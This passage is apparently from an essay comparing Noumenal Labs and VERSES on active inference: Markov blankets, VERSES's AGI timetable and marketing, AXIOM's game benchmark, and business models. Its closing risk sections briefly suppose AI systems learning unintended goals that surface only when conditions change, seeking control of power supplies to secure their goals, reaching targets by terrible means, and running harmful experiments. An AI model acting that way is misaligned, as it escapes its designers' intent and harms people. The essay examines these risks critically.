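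If the modest reading is right and Markov blankets are useful fictions, their mathematics can't establish the white paper's premise that the world is made of objects for our minds to mirror. Noumenal would then have to justify object-centred models by showing that they work better than the alternatives.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) offer what may be a middle position in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They propose a continuum on which a model moves from a mere tool towards a description of something real as it makes more specific claims about causes. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets cannot support the claims that the theory's proponents base on them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) stresses the difference between observing a system and intervening in it, and concludes that the blanket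 depends on the observer.

Intervening on the simulated cell would be a good test of the algorithm. If the cell's labels are right, disturbing the nucleus while holding the boundary particles to their recorded paths should change nothing outside the boundary. This would be easy to try in a simulation, but Beck and Ramstead report only passive observation.

### Alike at the boundary, different inside

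By design, a type that depends only on the boundary leaves out what is inside. The white paper's gas example shows the risk. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can have the same temperature, pressure and density as a harmless mixture of other gases, and push on its container in the same way, but a spark can make it explode.

In another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, Spector and Graham point out that kinetic theory and the Metropolis algorithm, a method of random sampling, move a gas's particles by different rules but give the same thermodynamics. The rules the particles follow therefore can't be inferred from data on the gas's bulk behaviour. Similarly, Beck's planner can't be distinguished by its outputs from the plain mapping that gives identical ones.

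Beck and Ramstead's definition still holds in the gas example, because statistics taken over every possible history would include the explosion. But a robot observes only some of those histories. It will put two things in the same type if they have behaved alike so far, so its predictions may fail when conditions change.

Active inference offers a partial remedy by letting the robot run a test. A raw egg and a boiled egg look the same, but if you spin both, stop them with a finger and let go, the raw one starts turning again because the liquid inside never stopped. A robot unsure about an egg could learn to do this. It could not safely experiment on the gas, so it would need a hydrogen sensor or a person to tell it what was in the tank.

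## How Noumenal's public case differs from that of VERSES

Neither Ramstead nor Beck seems to have compared the two companies in public, so this comparison relies on the companies' own documents. It is partly historical, because on 18 June 2026 VERSES (2026) announced that it intended to stop its AI research and development and look for other business.

### Superintelligence, with and without a timetable

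Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, set out VERSES's aims. Jason Fox and both of the company's founders were among the co-authors. They wanted to connect people, robots, sensors and software into a network whose members share beliefs, and they called the result "shared intelligence". They expected general and superhuman AI to emerge from this network rather than from one very large model. They also gave a timetable:

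| Stage | What the system does | Popular equivalent | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Updates beliefs, and acts to learn or to reach preferred outcomes | None given | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it would come to believe after each action | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Models the perspectives of its users and of other AIs | None given | 2 years |
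| Shared | Emerges from many such systems and people working together | Artificial superintelligence | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory input, not conscious. The first three dates have passed, even counting from the revised version of January 2024. But the stages describe how a system plans, while most people use "AGI" to mean the range of things a system can do. Friston and colleagues already listed the proof of principle for the "sophisticated" stage as established, citing a 2017 paper. A small program that planned this way in a single game would seem to qualify, so the timetable was less ambitious than the term "AGI" suggests.

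VERSES's publicity went further. On 19 December 2023, the company took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, as Wright (2023) reported that day in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, VERSES chief executive Gabriel René wrote that his company qualified for this help. He announced a "significant internal breakthrough" that allowed active inference agents to work at scale, "matching and often surpassing" the best deep learning. He also conceded that the company was "still in the early stages".

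In its press release that day, VERSES (2023) told investors only that its agents "may soon be able to match and surpass" deep learning. A follow-up post, VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, was closer to the press release than to the letter. In it, the company defined the breakthrough as developing active inference at scale, described much of the work as still in progress, and argued that AI research should not aspire to AGI in the sense of one central system. This was an odd position for a company that was asking for help because it was supposedly close to AGI. In *Letter from the CEO*, René tried to reconcile these positions by calling AGI a means to what civilisation could achieve with it.

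René alone signed the open letter, so nothing ties its wording to Ramstead.

Noumenal has announced no such breakthrough and has given no date for AGI. In its white paper, Ramstead and colleagues want machines that improve people's understanding and their ability to act "without replacing or displacing us". They also discuss how to design a "machine super intelligence", and the company's Bluesky banner reads "Collective Superintelligence at Scale". VERSES, too, had wanted people to be "integral participants" in its network. The two companies therefore have similar long-term aims. They differ more clearly in how close they said they were to achieving them, which matters a good deal to investors.

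The promise not to replace people is also hard to reconcile with Noumenal's robotics work, where one goal is for each operator to supervise more robots. Noumenal's partner is short of workers, so the first mowers may only fill vacancies. The white paper doesn't explain what "without replacing" would require once those vacancies are filled.

### Where the objects come from

Both companies wanted active inference to handle bigger problems. *From pixels to planning* (2024), a paper from VERSES's research programme, notes that applications of active inference had been "largely limited to small-scale problems". To address this, it proposes the renormalising generative model, which describes data at several levels of detail.

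In a black-and-white video, a block of four neighbouring pixels can show 16 patterns, but if only three of them ever appear, the model needs only three states for that block. The next level up treats groups of blocks in the same way, and also summarises short sequences of states as single events. After several levels, one state might stand for "a ball crosses the screen", and the model can plan with such events instead of pixels. Information also flows downwards, so recognising the event helps the model interpret an ambiguous block. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026) explains the method for people who want to rebuild it, and came out two months after VERSES announced its withdrawal from AI.

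This method starts by grouping things that are close together, whereas Noumenal's blanket detection looks for a boundary that separates an inside from its surroundings. VERSES's next system was much more like Noumenal's. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games in four steps:

1. It assigns each pixel to one of several coloured blobs, each with a position, a colour, a width and a height.
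2. It sorts the blobs into types by their colour and shape.
3. It predicts each blob's movement with one of a set of simple laws, such as "falling" or "bouncing", that all the blobs share. Each law has the form x(t+1) = D x(t) + b + noise, with its own D and b.
4. It chooses which law applies from the blob's state and type, the nearest other blob and the player's action. It predicts the reward from the same information.

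AXIOM starts small and grows. When it meets new data y, it keeps using its best existing component c only if

E[log p(y | c)] ≥ log p₀(y) + log α

where p₀ is the probability of the data under an empty component and α sets how readily the model grows. Otherwise it adds a component, up to a fixed limit. Every 500 frames it looks for components to merge, which lets it turn several separate misses into the rule that a ball hitting the bottom of the screen costs points. It plans by expected free energy, and the information it seeks is about how objects interact.

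The researchers built ten games for the test and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. They compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents known for learning from little data, BBF and DreamerV3. The scores are total rewards, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
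| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. The paper's text nonetheless describes it as higher or on par in every game. AXIOM trailed BBF in Drive by about five times the standard error, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead in Impact is small enough to be noise.

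Still, AXIOM did this without a neural network and with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. Each update of its model took 18 milliseconds, while DreamerV3's took 221.

The last column is awkward for both companies. Removing the information-gain term, which Ramstead and colleagues consider active inference's main advantage, raised the average reward in eight of the ten games. *AXIOM* attributes this to curiosity, which drew the agent towards states that were informative but reduced its reward. In the term's defence, the averages include all the reward lost to exploring but exclude any benefit after the limit of 10,000 steps, and the researchers had designed the games so that learning would not depend on difficult exploration. The mowing robot's grey patch would be a fairer test, because one extra look there can prevent damage to a blade.

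VERSES gave its investors a simpler account. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Investor presentation summary* lists the claim that the technology outperforms "Google DeepMind's top models", along with an outside validation that found 60% better gameplay and learning seven times as fast. DreamerV3 is a Google DeepMind model, but it is specialized for learning games and control tasks. An investor could easily have taken "top models" to mean the company's large general-purpose models.

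I think AXIOM mostly closed the gap between the two companies' methods in structure, but not in where that structure comes from.

VERSES already had an agent, AXIOM, that worked in toy games and had several of the features Noumenal was still planning. *AXIOM* cites Beck and Ramstead's detection paper for the idea of learning behaviour once per type of object, and its acknowledgements thank Beck. The agent also adds a component when the existing ones don't fit. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2026 that creating a new object to explain a new situation was an advantage of his physics discovery method. AXIOM also switches between simple laws, which is how Beck and Ramstead planned to fix their own algorithm's poor predictions.

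VERSES and Noumenal differ in where their objects come from. AXIOM's designers decided in advance that an object is a blob and that its type depends on its looks, and they list these assumptions as a limitation. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Noumenal defines types by behaviour at the boundary, so a change of colour shouldn't matter. That criterion is better in principle for a field where rocks and dead weeds are the same grey, but Noumenal has yet to show that its algorithm can pick out the rocks.

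In March 2025 Noumenal Labs announced an essay, "Filling the gaps in active inference", about "key gaps" in the best current applications. The opening post of the announcement doesn't name the gaps, but the white paper suggests two candidates, finding objects without human labels and building new models continuously. If those are the gaps, *AXIOM* partly filled both, at least in simple games. Its agent picks out objects as blobs in raw pixels without human labels, and it adds components to its model as it plays. *AXIOM* leaves for future work how to learn the agent's built-in assumptions from data.

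### Genius and the marketplace of models

VERSES's main product was Genius, a platform that businesses could use to build agents that make predictions and decisions under uncertainty. The company eventually focused on finance. According to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary*, it prioritized portfolio management, and pilots with a global asset manager had led to recurring revenue. Total revenue was still only $417,932 in a quarter, and the company was losing a lot of money.

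Noumenal's white paper also proposes finance as a market, because price data change at several speeds and have causes that are hard to separate. It also proposes turning recordings of real scenes into video-game objects that already move realistically. The later choice of robots distinguishes Noumenal from Genius, but not from all of VERSES's work. VERSES's *Why Learn if You Can Infer*, a post about robot planning and control, promotes the Spatial Web, a set of technical standards for "grounding AI in physical, semantic, and contextual environments".

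In their June 2025 interview, Ramstead and Fox described Noumenal's product as a "marketplace of models". Robots would load and combine specialised models as needed, instead of relying on one model for everything. For instance, a mower that came across an irrigation pipe might fetch a model of pipes. They also discussed a "Docker for robotics", referring to Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run on another computer.

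Much of this comes from the earlier ecosystem. Friston and colleagues had wanted agents to hand tasks to more specialised agents, and VERSES wanted to assemble large models from small, well-understood ones. Beck still prefers "collective specialized intelligences" to AGI. But agents in VERSES's network exchange beliefs as they operate, while a marketplace mainly distributes models, so a robot could use someone else's model of a rock without a live connection to that person's robots. A marketplace is a more ordinary business and doesn't need such wide adoption. It still needs a common format, or a rock model from one developer won't work with a grass model from another.

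Ownership could become a problem. VERSES gave its modelling language to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a standards body, in the hope that others would adopt it freely. Noumenal does not appear to have published terms for who would own the marketplace's data and models. Those terms are important because Ramstead and Fox discussed having a community collect the data. On a solar farm, for example, the landowner, the mowing company, the remote operators and Noumenal could all claim the recordings. If Noumenal kept the resulting models, contributors would have to rent a product they had helped build.

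### Shared models and shared goals

Friston and colleagues expected that agents with shared generative models would come to share goals. In their example, you and five friends are in a dark room, each touching a different part of a large animal. One of you reports a trunk and another a tail, and you soon agree that it is an elephant. You can agree because you all already have the same concepts of trunks and tails.

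But agents could agree about what the world is like and still disagree about what to do. Active inference might resolve this, because it treats preferences as part of the generative model, so agents that shared an entire model would also share their preferences. However, Friston and colleagues claim only that interacting agents will come to share at least some parts of a model. They also warn that a network of agents could settle into something like the relationship between predators and prey. In such a relationship, a predator that understands its prey better catches more of it.

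VERSES also proposed giving AI "self-limiting" goals, like a body's goal of keeping its temperature within a range, instead of a reward to maximise without end. A robot whose goal is to keep its battery between 60% and 80% has no use for charge beyond that range. But it might still seek more control over the power supply if that made staying in the range more certain. The other proposal was the IEEE standards, which VERSES compared to the standards for power sockets. These would help machines from different makers work together, whether for good or bad purposes. Friston and colleagues expected that society would also need regulation and new ethical norms.

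Noumenal's claim is more cautious in one respect. Ramstead and colleagues call a common way of representing the world "a prerequisite for authentic alignment", which leaves room for other requirements. But they don't name any, and they conclude that this "enables mutual understanding and alignment". Two agents can understand a situation in almost the same way and still have opposing goals, as chess players do.

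A common representation could help in a different way, by letting people find out what a machine wants. Suppose one mower puts the chance of a rock at 50% and rates a broken blade as 3 times as bad as an uncut patch of weeds. Another puts the chance at 20% and rates a broken blade as 12 times as bad. Each should skip the patch if the odds of a rock, multiplied by the relative cost, come to more than 1:

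0.5 / 0.5 × 3 = 3

0.2 / 0.8 × 12 = 3

Both mowers skip it. If they interpret their sensors the same way, new evidence multiplies both results by the same factor, so they will keep making the same choices between mowing and skipping. Nobody could separate their beliefs from their preferences by watching those choices. This is close to Beck's point that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is planning.

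If people could read the mower's beliefs directly, they could work out its preferences from its choices. This is probably the best argument for Noumenal's position, although Ramstead and colleagues don't make it. Reading the beliefs would require labels that people interpret correctly, and the detection algorithm's labels for the swinging balls of Newton's cradle were ambiguous. Working out the preferences would reveal a bad goal but not correct it.

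### Beck's view of the risks

In the January 2026 interview, Beck warned that AI risk was well outside his expertise, then said he worries that people will hand over their thinking to machines and end up as "reward function selectors", who only approve or reject what an AI has done. He is less worried about this than some people are, because he thinks people are adaptable and curious, and he compares AI to the tractor, which freed most people from farm work. He is more concerned about malicious people than about AI that goes rogue.

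He did not fear rogue AI because the technology was "not that advanced", people specify its goals, and they will keep it under review. The first reason is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can control several kinds of robot without further training. The second holds only if a system adopts the goal its designers specify. Training can instead produce a system with a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards, and the difference may show only when conditions change.

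Beck does think careless goals are dangerous. An AI told to end world hunger might do it by killing everyone. He would start by estimating a reward function from how people behave now and the outcomes they get, so that the AI at first aims for roughly the same results. People would then change the target outcomes a little at a time and check the consequences.

In the simplest version, the reward for an outcome is the logarithm of how often it occurs. If 9% of people go hungry, the reward for a person being fed exceeds the reward for that person going hungry by ln(0.91 / 0.09), or about 2.3. Moving the target to 8% raises the difference only to about 2.4, but moving it to zero makes the difference infinite, so preventing one case of hunger would outweigh everything else. Small steps are therefore safer than "end world hunger".

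They are not safe in every case. A capable system could still reach a modest target by terrible means if those means affected something nobody had measured. The starting point also includes whatever is wrong with the world today, which an AI would preserve until somebody chose to change it.

Noumenal's plan to build machines that act like scientists adds its own risk, because the most informative experiment may be harmful. Beck gives the example of a robot that has never seen a beach ball. A child would poke the ball, and the robot should do something similarly gentle, but the best experiment might be to kick it as hard as possible. Beck would therefore test such robots in simulation first and put safety limits on any AI that runs a laboratory.

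Ramstead does not appear to have published his own position on these risks. The closest he has come is in two white papers he co-wrote. In the VERSES paper, he and his co-authors discuss biased data and abuses of power, and say they are "not pessimistic". The Noumenal paper treats alignment as a matter of mutual understanding, and doesn't discuss what to do about a machine that understands people well but has different goals.
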